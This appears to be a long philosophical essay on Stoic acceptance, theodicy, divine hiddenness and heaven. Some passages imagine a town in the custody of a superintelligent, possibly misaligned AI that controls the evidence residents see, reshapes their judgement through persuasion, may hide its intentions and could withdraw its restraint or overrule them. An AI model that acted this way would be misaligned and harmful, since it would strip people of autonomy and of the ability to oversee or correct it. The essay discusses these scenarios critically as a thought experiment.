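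In the Stoic image of a dog tied to a moving cart, the dog can decide only how it feels about the journey. In chapter 17 of the *Handbook*, Epictetus compares people to actors, who have more to do. The author of the play decides whether it is long or short, and whether you play a ruler, a private citizen, a poor man or a cripple. Your job is to play the part well, which the author can't do for you. An actor with a few lines as a beggar can still give a better performance than the man playing the king.

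### Why a Stoic still calls the doctor

The Stoics taught that virtue is the only good and is enough for happiness, so a virtuous person would be as happy under torture as at home with her family. They called health, wealth and reputation "indifferents", because having them makes nobody's life better. But they held that some indifferents are preferred, meaning it is normally right to choose them over their opposites. A Stoic who falls ill therefore calls the doctor, and one whose neighbour is hungry brings food.

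Ancient critics thought it was incoherent for the Stoics to say that health is worth pursuing but is not a good. If health contributes to happiness, it is a good. If it doesn't, and happiness is the goal of everything we do, there seems to be no reason to pursue it. Epictetus answered with the example of a ball game. The players know the ball is worth nothing in itself, but they run hard to catch it because they care about playing well. The example shows how someone can try hard for a thing she doesn't value for its own sake. It is less convincing when applied to feeding a hungry neighbour, since the reason for feeding him seems to be that hunger is bad for him.

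Some modern scholars offer the Stoics a different answer. People don't know what Zeus has planned, so their natural preference for health is the best guide to what he wants them to pursue. Chrysippus, whom Epictetus quotes, said that if he knew he was fated to be ill now, he would want to be ill. Likewise, if a foot had a mind, it would want to get muddy when the person had to cross a muddy road. This answer gives a Stoic a reason to look after her health only if she believes that Zeus has a plan worth following.

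The Stoics advised people to act "with reservation", intending to do something unless events prevent it, so that their well-being would not depend on results. Epictetus's example is a trip to the public baths, where people splash, push, shout and steal. A bather should tell himself beforehand that he wants to bathe and also to keep his will in harmony with nature. If somebody steals his clothes, he can still achieve the second aim. The same habit would let a doctor do everything she could for a patient without feeling that his death had made her work worthless.

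A Stoic could accept what he did not control and still disobey those in power. Epictetus, in *Discourses*, admires the senator Helvidius Priscus, whom the emperor Vespasian ordered to stay away from the Senate. Helvidius replied that Vespasian could remove him from the Senate, but that he had to attend while he was a member. When Vespasian told him to keep quiet, he said he would if nobody asked for his opinion. Vespasian threatened to kill him, and Helvidius answered that killing was the emperor's part and dying without fear was his own. He was eventually put to death. In Epictetus's view, Helvidius did some good, though he was only one man, by setting a fine example. Epictetus compares him to the purple stripe that stands out on a toga.

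### Whether acceptance depends on providence

Epictetus told people to wish for things to happen as they do happen, which goes further than putting up with them. This is a strange thing to wish if a flood has just destroyed your village, but the Stoics justified it by appealing to providence.

1. A rational and good god directs everything that happens.
2. So whatever happens serves the good of the whole world.
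3. Each person is a part of that world and shares in the reason that directs it.
4. So each person has reason to welcome what happens, even when it hurts her.

Unlike the God of classical theism, the Stoic god is a physical being, present in everything, and the Stoics sometimes identified him with nature itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus*, Epictetus believed that this god was entirely benevolent and that human minds were fragments of his mind. On this view, a person who welcomes events agrees with a mind that includes her own, so she does not think of herself as giving in to a stranger.

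In his *Meditations*, the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, who ruled from 161 to 180, repeatedly considers what would follow if providence did not rule the world and it were instead a chance arrangement of atoms, as the Epicureans held. In Book 12 he tells himself that if there is only chaos, he should be glad to have a mind that can govern itself in the storm. But in Book 6 he asks why he would want to stay in a world that was only a jumble, and says that if providence rules it, he reveres and trusts the ruler. He seems to have thought that he could stay calm in either world, but could feel reverence only in one ruled by providence.

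Scholars still disagree about how much Stoic ethics owes to Stoic theology. Julia Annas, in *The Morality of Happiness* (1993), argued that the early Stoics worked out their ethics independently and added the theology later. She pointed out that Chrysippus taught ethics before physics, which included theology, and that his remarks about basing ethics on the cosmos come from his books on physics. She also argued that if ethics is based on the cosmos, people's morality comes from outside them, which Kant considered a serious fault in an ethical theory. According to *Eudaimonism and Theology in Stoic Accounts of Virtue*, Annas accepts that Cleanthes and the later Roman Stoics thought of virtue in religious terms, but regards this as a departure from the school's main view.

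John Cooper replied that nature as a whole was part of the foundation of Stoic ethics. The Stoics defined the goal of life as living in agreement with nature, which Cooper reads as thinking about one's situation as Zeus does. Betegh (2003), in *Cosmological Ethics in the Timaeus and Early Stoicism*, sides with Cooper. He points out that Chrysippus's book *On Ends*, which was certainly about ethics, defines a virtuous life as one guided by experience of what happens by nature. He also argues that teaching ethics first proves little, because a good teacher may start with what students find familiar and explain the foundations later. Betegh's evidence makes Cooper's reading of Chrysippus the more likely one. Epictetus believed in providence, though *Stoic Lessons in Liberation* argues that his ethics doesn't need it.

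The American philosopher Lawrence Becker tried to build a Stoicism without providence in *A New Stoicism* (1998). He thought modern science had discredited the idea that nature has a purpose for people to follow, so he replaced "follow nature" with "follow the facts". His Stoic learns as much as she can about the world, herself and other people, and then decides what to do in light of all her aims. He saw virtue as the perfection of this ability to reason and act. Becker still held that virtue is the only good and is enough for happiness, and he did not think a Stoic had to give up joy.

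Becker's version of Stoicism keeps the division between what is and is not up to us, and the practice of acting with reservation. It also gives a woman whose village has flooded reason to face the fact and start rebuilding. But it gives her no reason to be glad of the flood, because having to take a fact into account doesn't make it welcome. If the cosmos isn't good, a Stoic can accept events in the sense of not wasting her life raging at them, but she can't reasonably wish for them all.

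### Evidence from Stoic training

Several researchers have taught Stoic ideas to people under strain. *The Effectiveness of a Stoicism‐Based Educational Package on Psychological Distress and Self‐Efficacy* reports a randomised trial with patients on haemodialysis, who rely on a machine to clean their blood. The patients watched videos, listened to podcasts and discussed the ideas in person. The training seemed to reduce their distress, but it did not significantly increase their confidence in their ability to cope. All the patients came from one centre, and the researchers tested them only once after the training, a month later. The patients also knew about the training, which may have influenced their answers.

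*Can stoic training develop medical student empathy and resilience?* describes a course that included negative visualisation, which means imagining what might go wrong. In interviews, students linked the practice to better planning and more empathy for patients. The questionnaire results were mixed, and too few students took part to draw firm conclusions from them.

Merely hiding one's feelings is not what Epictetus taught. *The pitfalls of "toughing it out"*, a review of research on cancer patients, distinguishes Stoic philosophy from the everyday "stoicism" of suppressing emotion, which it links to more stress and lower well-being. The training studies provide some evidence that Stoic exercises ease distress. They don't test whether people can make their happiness independent of events, or whether believing in providence makes the exercises work better.

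### Whether anything can overpower a person's choice

In the first chapter of the *Discourses*, Epictetus tells a tyrant who threatens to chain him that the tyrant can chain his leg, but "my will not even Zeus himself can overpower". Zeus then explains that he would have made Epictetus's body and property free too if he could. Since he couldn't, Zeus gave Epictetus a small part of himself, the power to choose and to judge impressions.

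Epictetus argued that even Zeus can't force a decision on you, because a forced decision would not be yours. He considered this logically impossible, like arranging for a child to be born before its parents. But the argument shows only that nobody can make you choose against your own judgement. Somebody might still change your judgement, and you would then choose differently, though the choice would still be yours. The early Stoics knew that a mind could be damaged. In his lives of the philosophers, Diogenes Laertius reports that Chrysippus thought even a virtuous person could lose her virtue through drunkenness or melancholy, though Cleanthes disagreed.

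The residents of a town in AI custody could use much of Epictetus's advice. They could treat the town's future as outside their power, raise their children well, and refuse, like Helvidius, to say what they didn't believe. They would have no reason to welcome the AI's decisions as providence, since a misaligned AI does not aim at their good. Their situation would be closer to Marcus's world of atoms. Before anyone built such an AI, a Stoic would also have reason to try to prevent it, because freedom from its rule would be a preferred indifferent and the outcome would depend partly on what people did. Once the AI was in control, her inner freedom would depend on whether it could reshape her judgement, something Vespasian could attempt with Helvidius only through threats.

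Existing AI models are far weaker than a superintelligence, but they are already good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and then rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

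In a second experiment, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which cut its factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. In another experiment, the AI persuaded people to give Save the Children an average of 14.7 pence more from a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did.

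Epictetus relied on people's ability to examine an impression before accepting it, so the finding about false claims matters most for his view. In these conversations, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and how far participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

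None of this shows that an AI can take over a person's will. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policies, and had little reason to be on their guard. Of those who initially opposed a proposal, 52 per cent still did not support it after talking to the AI. The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. They did not study people with Stoic training, or test whether an AI could change someone's character or deepest values.

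But an AI with custody of a town could talk to the residents every day from childhood, rather than in a single 14-minute conversation. It could also write their schoolbooks and decide what news reached them. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make such effects last or grow.

Persuasion does not always threaten inner freedom. Epictetus spent his life trying to change his students' minds, and he thought Medea, who killed her children in Greek myth, would have spared them if someone had clearly shown her that she was wrong. His students could argue with him, read other philosophers or go home. If the AI controlled all the evidence, a resident might examine every impression as carefully as he advised and still reach the conclusions it steered her toward. She would be calm, and in his sense nobody would have forced her to choose anything. Epictetus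 could trust Zeus not to deceive people in this way because he believed Zeus had given them reason for their own good.

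## Why an all-powerful being might hold back

Epictetus thought that even Zeus could not overrule a person's will. Many Jewish and Christian thinkers hold instead that God could control much more than he does but chooses not to. They usually explain that people can have certain goods, such as courage or freely chosen love, only if God limits his control.

### Hick on difficulty and distance

The British philosopher John Hick gave the best-known modern version of this explanation in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). The book is a theodicy, an attempt to explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow evil. Hick drew on Irenaeus, a second-century bishop of Lyon, who taught that God made people in his image but they had to grow into his likeness. Hick thought God created people immature and put them in a world where they could become better, a process he called soul-making.

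Hick thought that virtues people develop by facing temptation and hardship are worth more than virtues God could have given them ready-made. Developing virtues this way requires a world where things can go wrong. Hick imagined a world where nothing could go wrong, in which a murderer's knife turns to paper and stolen money reappears in the bank's safe. Nobody there could be hurt, so nobody could be brave or generous. Nature would have no fixed laws, because it would have to keep changing to protect people.

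Soul-making also requires what Hick called epistemic distance, meaning that God's existence is not obvious. He thought that people created directly in God's presence would be too overwhelmed by his power and goodness to come to love him freely. The world is therefore ambiguous, and people can see it either as God's creation or as purely natural. The philosophy blogger exapologist (2008), in *Notes on Hick's "Soul-Making Theodicy"*, explains that these requirements are supposed to be logical, so even an omnipotent God could not avoid them.

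*A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976) sets out the core of Hick's argument in four steps.

1. Someone can be morally good and still bring about something that seems evil, if it is a necessary condition of an ultimately good state of affairs that he also brings about.
2. A relationship of love and trust between people and God is ultimately good.
3. The evils in question are a necessary condition of that relationship.
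4. So God can bring them about and still be morally good.

### Suffering that builds no character

The strongest objection is to step 3, because much suffering makes nobody better. A girl may die of leukaemia at three, before her character has had time to develop, and a prisoner may lose his mind under torture. *The Theodicy of John Hick* (1998), a dissertation defending Hick, lists excessive evil, insanity and animal pain among the standard criticisms, along with the worry that hardship may send a person into a downward spiral. Earp, in *God and the problem of evil*, also argues that soul-making is not enough to explain why a perfectly good God would allow evil.

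Hick answered that soul-making continues after death until everyone has reached the goal. He also argued that if suffering always did the sufferer good, other people would have no reason to pity or help anyone. But if the girl can finish growing up in another life without leukaemia, it is unclear why she needed it in this one. And if she suffers so that others can learn compassion, God seems to be using her merely as a means, which was Baier's complaint about purposes. God might compensate her later, but that would not mean she had agreed to suffer.

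Despite the objection, it is still plausible that, as Hick argues, people need difficulty, disappointment and some danger to develop an admirable character. But this need would explain only a much gentler world than the one people live in.

### Whether an evident God would coerce people

The American philosopher Michael Murray has a different reason for thinking that God must hide. *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance* (Lovering, 2004) explains it with Murray's example of being mugged at gunpoint. Murray would hand over his money, because the threat makes every other choice unreasonable. If God's existence were obvious, and everyone knew that he rewarded obedience with eternal bliss and punished disobedience with eternal damnation, at least some people would be in the same position whenever they faced a moral choice. They would behave well, but they would not be responsible for the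 characters they developed.

In a lecture on Murray, Spiegel explains that how far a threat coerces someone depends partly on how harmful and how imminent the consequences seem to them. Hell is as harmful as a threat can be, so God has to make it seem less immediate to avoid coercing people. A smoker may accept that cigarettes kill and still light one because the danger doesn't feel close. In Murray's view, God's hiddenness makes hell feel less immediate in a similar way.

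This reasoning depends heavily on the threat of hell. A believer who agrees with Metz that eternal damnation would be unjust has much less reason to think that an evident God would coerce anyone. The Bible also gives Murray little support, since the Israelites made a golden calf only weeks after God spoke to them at Sinai. McKim (2001), in *God's Hiddenness and the Possibility of Moral Action*, finds it plausible that a close and lasting relationship with God would reduce people's moral autonomy, but less plausible that somewhat more evidence of his existence would do so.

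Lovering argues that God's hiding can also stop people from developing a moral character. Suppose Smith always does the right thing but believes, through no fault of his own, that none of his actions is right or wrong. According to Lovering, Smith isn't becoming a good person, because he never intends to do good. Some people are in Smith's position because they conclude from God's hiddenness that there is no God, and therefore that nothing is right or wrong. There may be few of them, but Murray also claims only that an evident God would coerce *some* people.

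### Schellenberg's argument from hiddenness

The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg thinks God seems hidden because he does not exist. He published his argument in 1993 and has revised it since. The latest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* is roughly as follows.

1. If God exists, he perfectly loves every finite person.
2. If he perfectly loves them, he is always open to a conscious, two-way relationship with anyone capable of one.
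3. If he is always open to this, then nobody capable of it ever fails to believe in him, unless they are resisting him.
4. Some people who are capable of the relationship, and are not resisting, do not believe that God exists.
5. So God does not exist.

Schellenberg supports the first premise by arguing that God would be the greatest possible person, and that a person with perfect love would be greater than one without it. The second premise comes from his view of love. If God loves Anna, he wants her to flourish and also wants a relationship with her for its own sake, so he would never put that relationship out of her reach. Anna might do so herself, for example by avoiding anyone who could convince her that God exists.

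For the third premise, Schellenberg argues that Anna can't have a conscious relationship with someone she doesn't believe in, and can't make herself believe just by trying. His evidence for the fourth, in *Divine Hiddenness*, includes former believers who want their faith back, lifelong seekers, converts to religions without a God, and people whose cultures never gave them the idea of one.

Some theologians reject the first premise because they think God is too far beyond human categories to be either loving or unloving. This avoids the argument, but it gives up the compassionate God that al-Ghazali told believers to trust.

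Most replies challenge the second premise by suggesting reasons why a loving God might stay hidden for a time. He might wait until Anna would come to him out of love instead of fear or a wish to please her parents. He might want people to search for him together, or to long for him more deeply. Schellenberg answers that Anna could grow in these ways within a relationship with God, which would always leave her more to discover.

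The philosopher Stephen Maitzen points out that such reasons also fail to explain where unbelievers live. About 95 per cent of people in Saudi Arabia are Muslim and about 95 per cent of people in Thailand are Buddhist, so at most 5 per cent of Thais believe in God. It is hard to believe that Thais are about twenty times more likely than Saudis to have motives that need improving. God might have other reasons for hiding that humans could not expect to discover. That is difficult to disprove, but it doesn't explain the purpose of the hiding, as Hick and Murray were trying to do.

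Other critics think Anna could begin a relationship with God by hoping, rather than believing, that he exists. Still others deny the fourth premise, saying that all unbelievers are resisting God. The eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards blamed their unbelief on "a dreadful stupidity of mind". But people who have never heard of God can hardly be resisting him, and many doubters badly want to believe.

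Schellenberg's argument is strongest against a God who wants a personal relationship with everyone. It would be weaker against a God who mainly wants people to be virtuous and care for one another, since people can do that without believing in him.

### Whether a hidden God could give people both worlds

*On the Axiology of a Hidden God* (Lougheed, 2018) considers another reason for God to hide: doing so might make the world better. God's existence may bring an afterlife, final justice, and a purpose for every evil, but people have more privacy and autonomy if he doesn't exist. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that God would know exactly what it is like to be each person, so nobody's thoughts would be private. But people who didn't know that God existed could still *experience* privacy. A world with a hidden God would therefore have all the goods of his existence and the experience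 of the goods of his absence.

A relationship with God seems to be one good that hiding would prevent. Lougheed answers with Andrew Cullison's example of Sally, who becomes close to someone she talks to by computer but believes is a program. If Sally can have a real relationship with a person she doesn't believe exists, perhaps nonbelievers can have one with God.

Lougheed doesn't think his case succeeds as it stands. Someone who survives a terrible attack would find comfort in knowing that the evil served some purpose, and she would lose that comfort if God hid. Lougheed sees no principled way to weigh that comfort against the experience of privacy, so he suspends judgement.

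Hendricks and Lougheed raise a more serious difficulty in *Undermining the Axiological Solution to Divine Hiddenness*. Suppose someone hides cameras in Sally's bathroom and streams the video online. Even if she never finds out and feels she has as much privacy as before, she has lost it. The same seems true of autonomy, and if people value running their own lives, merely feeling that they do is a poor substitute.

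### Contraction and self-emptying

Hick's God keeps his power and hides it. Some Jewish and Christian thinkers have suggested that God made room for others by limiting himself.

The Jewish mystic Isaac Luria (1534–1572) taught that creation began with *tzimtzum*, or contraction. In his account, God's infinite light filled everything and left no room for a world, so God withdrew to make an empty space. God then sent light into the space, but the vessels meant to hold it broke and scattered its sparks. People help repair the damage by keeping God's commandments, so the contraction leaves them important work.

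Later Jewish thinkers disagreed about whether God had really withdrawn. Schneur Zalman of Liadi, who founded the Chabad movement in the late eighteenth century, taught that God had only concealed himself, so that creatures seem separate from him although he still fills everything. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose mother was murdered at Auschwitz, argued in a 1984 lecture that God gave up his power completely when he created the world, and did not stop the Holocaust because he could not. This view clears God of neglect, but it also means that people cannot expect him to rescue them.

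Christians call God's self-limitation *kenosis*, from the Greek for emptying. Paul's letter to the Philippians describes Christ as emptying himself and taking the form of a servant. The nineteenth-century Lutheran theologian Gottfried Thomasius took this to mean that the Son of God gave up omnipotence and omniscience while he lived as a man. In the twentieth century, Jürgen Moltmann combined the idea with *tzimtzum* and argued that God had also limited himself in creating the world.

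Theologians who accept non-competing agency think God doesn't have to contract to make room for people. A superintelligence would have to, so contraction is a better model for its restraint than for God's.

### Yudkowsky on being helped too much

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has asked how a superintelligence, even a benevolent one, could avoid making human lives unimportant. *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses the Culture, a fictional civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its people live in luxury for about four hundred years, while superintelligences called Minds run the ships and large settlements. The Minds are mostly kind, but they can do anything important better and faster than humans can.

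Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but he doesn't obviously need them. Yudkowsky thinks Christianity has the same problem. He argues that the Minds don't need humans, but humans "need to be needed", and small jobs that a Mind could do instantly would not meet that need. He would rather keep superintelligences out of human affairs and let people become more intelligent themselves, at a pace that suits them. One reader objected that somebody would choose to increase their intelligence immediately and would then overshadow everyone else.

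In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways help can do harm. It can be so effective that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, or people can rely on it so much that they stop trying. He gives the example of parents who leave a child a hundred million dollars. The child could still do plenty of things, but may not be motivated enough to do them.

He also imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, gives you $250 and leaves. It seems to have done almost nothing. But suppose it would have foreseen any other choice you made and topped you up accordingly. If you earn *E*, you end up with

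max(*E*, $1,000,000),

so everything you earn below a million makes no difference. An AI that gave you a million dollars whatever you did would leave you with

*E* + $1,000,000,

and every dollar you earned would make you a dollar richer. The larger gift therefore leaves you more control over how much you end up with.

How much control you have depends on what the AI would have done if you had chosen differently, as well as on what it did. One might object that once the AI has given you the $250 and left, you will be poor if you stop working. That is true if we hold the gift fixed, but an AI that can predict you accurately would have given you more if you were going to stop.

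### The dilemma of known restraint

Suppose a fishing boat capsizes off a town in AI custody, and a woman rows out to save the crew. Everyone knows the AI could easily save them. If it would step in should she fail, the crew will live whether or not she is brave enough to row out. If it wouldn't step in, the crew may drown, and their families will see its restraint as neglect.

Believers have a similar problem, but they seldom know whether God will intervene in a particular case, and many trust that he will make things right for those who drowned. The residents would know what the AI could do and might know whether it would intervene. They also couldn't assume that it could offer an afterlife.

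Yudkowsky would prefer the AI to give people a world with better rules that are stable enough to understand and use. He compares this with the legal practice of following precedent, which lets people plan because they know how a court will decide. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know gravity has no exceptions. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a beneficial superintelligence that sets up such a world, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it.

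With fixed rules, the woman would know that the crew's lives depended on her, and the crew would have known the risk when they sailed. But a reader of *Free to Optimize* suspected that useful rules might be too complicated to work without an intelligence carrying them out. A rule that nobody may starve, for example, requires something to notice who is hungry and bring food. Unlike gravity, the AI could also suspend its rules, so it would still be choosing to let the crew drown. The families would have less to complain about if the residents had voted for the rule, as people accept some road deaths in order to drive.

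The AI could instead conceal what it would do. If it secretly planned to save the crew, the woman would mistakenly feel that everything depended on her. If it planned to let them drown, the danger would be real, but the AI would be neglecting the crew. Yudkowsky doubts that people should want such a deception even if a superintelligence could manage it, because they want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. The same problem applies to Lougheed's hidden God.

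A third possibility is for the AI to prevent only the worst outcomes. It could stop people from drowning, starving or torturing one another, but leave them to cope with failed businesses, broken marriages and smaller disappointments. This answers the objection that crushing suffering builds no character, while keeping the kind of difficulty Hick thought people need. The woman would lose her chance to save a life, but few people would bring back smallpox to give nurses more opportunities to show courage.

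Partial rescue seems better than deception or a rule of never helping. The residents would have real stakes in their own lives, but not in the future of the species, which the AI would still decide and which concerned Yudkowsky most.

### Restraint that the AI could withdraw

In Genesis, God promises Noah that he will never again destroy the earth with a flood. He still has the power to do it, but believers rely on the promise because they think a perfectly good being would not break it. A misaligned AI might also leave people alone for centuries, but it would have no such reason to keep doing so if its plans changed, so they would still be under its domination.

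The AI could make its restraint more secure by giving up power, as Jonas thought God had done. It could give the residents a working off switch or shut itself down permanently. But its custody would then end, and nothing would stop someone from building another superintelligence. One reader of *Amputation of Destiny* similarly argued that the Culture needs its Minds to protect it from people who want power for themselves. An AI strong enough to prevent such a takeover would probably also be strong enough to overrule the residents.

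An AI's restraint can benefit people even if it might end. If a woman runs an orchard for ten years and the AI then takes the valley for a power station, she will still have fed her neighbours and taught her children to graft trees. The risk of losing the land would do more harm to projects that take several generations. People already plant oak woods that a war or a landslide might destroy, but they can reduce those risks by making treaties and terracing their hillsides. People living under the AI could only try to please it, without knowing whether that would make any difference.

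## Heaven as an existence in which everything is provided

If God holds back so that people can grow, he has less reason to once they have finished. Christians have usually described heaven as a place where nobody is ill, hungry or in danger, and where nobody can lose what they have. The Qur'an promises gardens with flowing rivers, and adds that God's approval is greater still. Believers who look forward to such a life need to explain why it would be good with nothing left to struggle for.

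### What people in heaven enjoy

Thomas Aquinas thought that perfect happiness consists in seeing God, which theologians call the beatific vision. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Eternal Life and Human Happiness*, which discusses a book on Aquinas by Christopher Brown, this vision is an act of the intellect, in which a person contemplates what God is. Delight, love and peace necessarily follow from it. Similarly, a mathematician is delighted when she finally understands a proof, but her aim was to understand it.

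Aquinas thought people in heaven would have one another's company and, after the resurrection, their bodies. He considered both fitting for creatures who are social and physical by nature, but he thought someone who saw God would be perfectly happy without either.

Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, described heaven as an endless journey. He believed that nobody can finish getting to know God, because God is infinite, and that each step closer increases a person's capacity and desire for God.

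Aquinas and Gregory of Nyssa disagreed about whether people in heaven ever stop wanting more. But they agreed that the main thing God provides there is himself, and that heaven is worth having for this rather than for its comfort.

### The Makropulos case

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that nobody had reason to want to live forever, in heaven or anywhere else. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a Czech play by Karel Čapek, who drinks an elixir that keeps her 42. After three hundred years everything bores her, and she refuses to drink it again. Williams argued that her boredom was more than bad luck, because everything that could happen to a woman of her character, and make sense to her, had already happened.

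Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. A woman who wants to see her children grow up has a reason to stay alive, but her wish to have a toothache treated gives her no such reason, since she wants the treatment only if she is going to be alive. He thought an immortal person would face a dilemma.

1. If her character stays the same, she will eventually satisfy or exhaust all her categorical desires, and life will become unbearably tedious.
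2. If her character keeps changing, she may escape boredom, but the person who lives on may not be her, or may want things that mean nothing to her now.
3. So she has no good reason to want to live forever.

*Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) applies a dilemma about immortality to religion: either heaven becomes unbearably boring, or the people who hope for it could never experience it as themselves.

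In the last chapter of Julian Barnes's novel *A History of the World in 10½ Chapters*, the narrator wakes up in a heaven that gives people whatever they want. He enjoys himself for thousands of years, then tires of it and wants to stop existing, as everyone there eventually does.

### Whether an endless life must be boring

The first half of the dilemma assumes that people need new kinds of experience, and that the number of kinds is limited. Timothy Chappell denies the second assumption. He points out that hearing the same opera again with a different cast can just as reasonably be called a new experience as a repetition, so nobody can count the possibilities and show that they run out. *Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception* suggests how Williams could answer. If Elina has already fallen in love with smooth, wealthy men from many countries, meeting another from a new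 country, such as Australia, would not relieve her boredom.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer denies the first assumption. Some pleasures wear out, but he thinks others are repeatable, including good food, sex and great music. He says he could keep returning to Bach's second partita for solo violin, as long as he didn't hear it too often. An immortal person could stay interested by rotating such pleasures and leaving enough time before repeating each one.

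Brian Ribeiro finds this short-sighted. He thinks no earthly pleasure could survive a billion years of repetition, and just as much of eternity would still remain afterward. But however long a woman had lived, her past would be finite, and she would remember only part of it. If she heard the partita once every ten years, the ten-thousandth performance might be no duller than the hundredth. Williams and Ribeiro haven't ruled out that she could still enjoy it, though Fischer hasn't shown that she would.

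*Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception* finds a different gap in Fischer's reply. When the writer Andrew Solomon was severely depressed, he arranged to do things he had always enjoyed, but they gave him no pleasure, and poor spacing wasn't the cause. The paper argues that an immortal person would probably also need good physical and mental health, and a firm idea of her place in the whole of reality. Christianity offers one such idea, but so does the French novelist Albert Camus, who thought people could live happily in defiance of a meaningless world. The argument therefore strengthens Fischer's reply without giving believers an advantage over everyone else.

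Only believers can reply that someone who gets to know God will always have more to discover, as Gregory holds. But endlessness alone does not make something interesting. The digits of pi also go on forever, and hardly anyone would want to spend eternity reading them. Gregory's answer depends on his belief that what people keep discovering is supremely good.

Aquinas would say that boredom involves wanting something you don't have, and that anyone who sees God has everything she could want. Many modern writers prefer Gregory's picture because it seems to deal better with boredom, but Hill (2018) argues that an unchanging heaven deals with it better. According to Hill, the boredom objection wrongly assumes that people get bored whenever they have no activity to keep them interested. A contented person sitting in the sun doesn't seem to need a series of new events, though an afternoon is very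 short compared with eternity.

### Whether the person in heaven would still be you

Ribeiro accepts that someone who saw God might never be bored, but he objects that she would no longer be the person who had hoped for heaven. The people he has in mind want to see their families again, read, play chess and listen to music. If all they wanted in heaven was to contemplate God, their desires would have changed so much that he thinks they would have ceased to exist, and someone else would be enjoying heaven in their place.

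Brown answers with Aquinas's principle that grace, the help God gives people, perfects human nature instead of destroying it. God changes a person's desires gradually, starting in this life and usually continuing in purgatory, where Catholics believe souls complete their preparation for heaven. Someone who does not yet want to contemplate God for its own sake can, with God's help, already want to become a person who does. Such desires are common. A man bored by opera might take lessons in it because he wants to love it as his wife does. If the lessons succeed, nobody would think he had been replaced.

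But gradual change does not guarantee that the same person survives. Removing one grain of sand from a heap still leaves a heap, but if you keep removing grains, the heap will eventually be gone. *Heavenly Immortality and the Plasticity of the Self* (2024) reviews the dispute, identifies two main issues behind it, and argues that making real progress requires defending a view on at least one of them.

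Brown's reply is better suited to the other worry in Williams's second step, that people have no reason to want what their later selves will enjoy. *Practical Identity* concedes that an afterlife could be meaningful for the people living it, but argues that it is absurd for us to look forward to it, because those people would not be the same as us in the way that matters for anticipation. A believer who already longs to love God more shares at least that aim with the person she hopes to become, unlike someone who hopes only for endless chess.

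### Free will in heaven

Christians have traditionally held that people in heaven are free and cannot sin. Pawl and Timpe (2009), in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, call the apparent conflict between these beliefs the problem of heavenly freedom. This problem also threatens a common explanation of evil, that God allows wrongdoing because free will is valuable enough to justify it. *Evil, Freedom and Heaven* (2017) presents this as a dilemma. If people in heaven are free, then God can have free people who never do wrong. If they aren't free, but heaven is still better than earth, then freedom seems less valuable than the explanation requires. In either case, it is hard to see why God didn't put everyone in heaven from the start.

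Compatibilists think a person can choose freely even if God, or some earlier cause, determines what she will choose. They can therefore say that God makes sure the blessed always choose well while leaving them just as free. Pawl and Timpe reply that God could then have done the same on earth and prevented every murder without making anyone less free. They concede that a compatibilist who can explain evil in some other way has solved the problem of heavenly freedom. Steven Cowan argues in *God, Heavenly Freedom, and Evil* that their criticisms have not undermined the compatibilist solution.

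One could also accept that the blessed can sin and that God may have to expel them. Augustine rejected this idea by comparing two people who enjoy the same blessings, only one of whom is certain that they will last. The one who is certain is happier, so people could not be perfectly happy in a heaven they might lose.

Or God might know what each person would freely do in any situation and keep the blessed out of situations in which they would sin. Pawl and Timpe compare this with a man called Smith, who is prone to adultery and whose wife knows exactly what would tempt him. If she always keeps him away from it, he never commits adultery, but he hasn't become a better man.

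Pawl and Timpe's own answer is that people can make themselves unable to sin. They point out that neither of them could bring himself to torture a child for a nickel. In another example, a woman called Teresa might once have been willing to steal from a homeless shelter to pay for a luxury holiday, but after years of good choices she can no longer see any reason to do it. Her character now rules out the theft, but she still acts freely because she formed that character through earlier choices that were not predetermined. The blessed are like this with every sin. They can still choose between good things, such as singing in the choir or playing the harp, or praying for all their descendants or for one friend.

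On Pawl and Timpe's view, God could not start with heaven because the people there would not have made themselves good, and so would not be free. This would be true even if he created exact copies of the blessed, with the same virtues and apparent memories.

Some critics doubt that choices between good things matter enough. Alvin Plantinga, whose account of free will Pawl and Timpe partly rely on, counts a choice as morally significant only if one of the options is wrong. Pawl and Timpe reply that a choice can matter morally when one good option is better than another, and that God himself cannot choose to do wrong. They add that even a perfect person could become more firmly attached to the good, just as someone twenty years sober is more secure in their sobriety than someone who has just stopped drinking.

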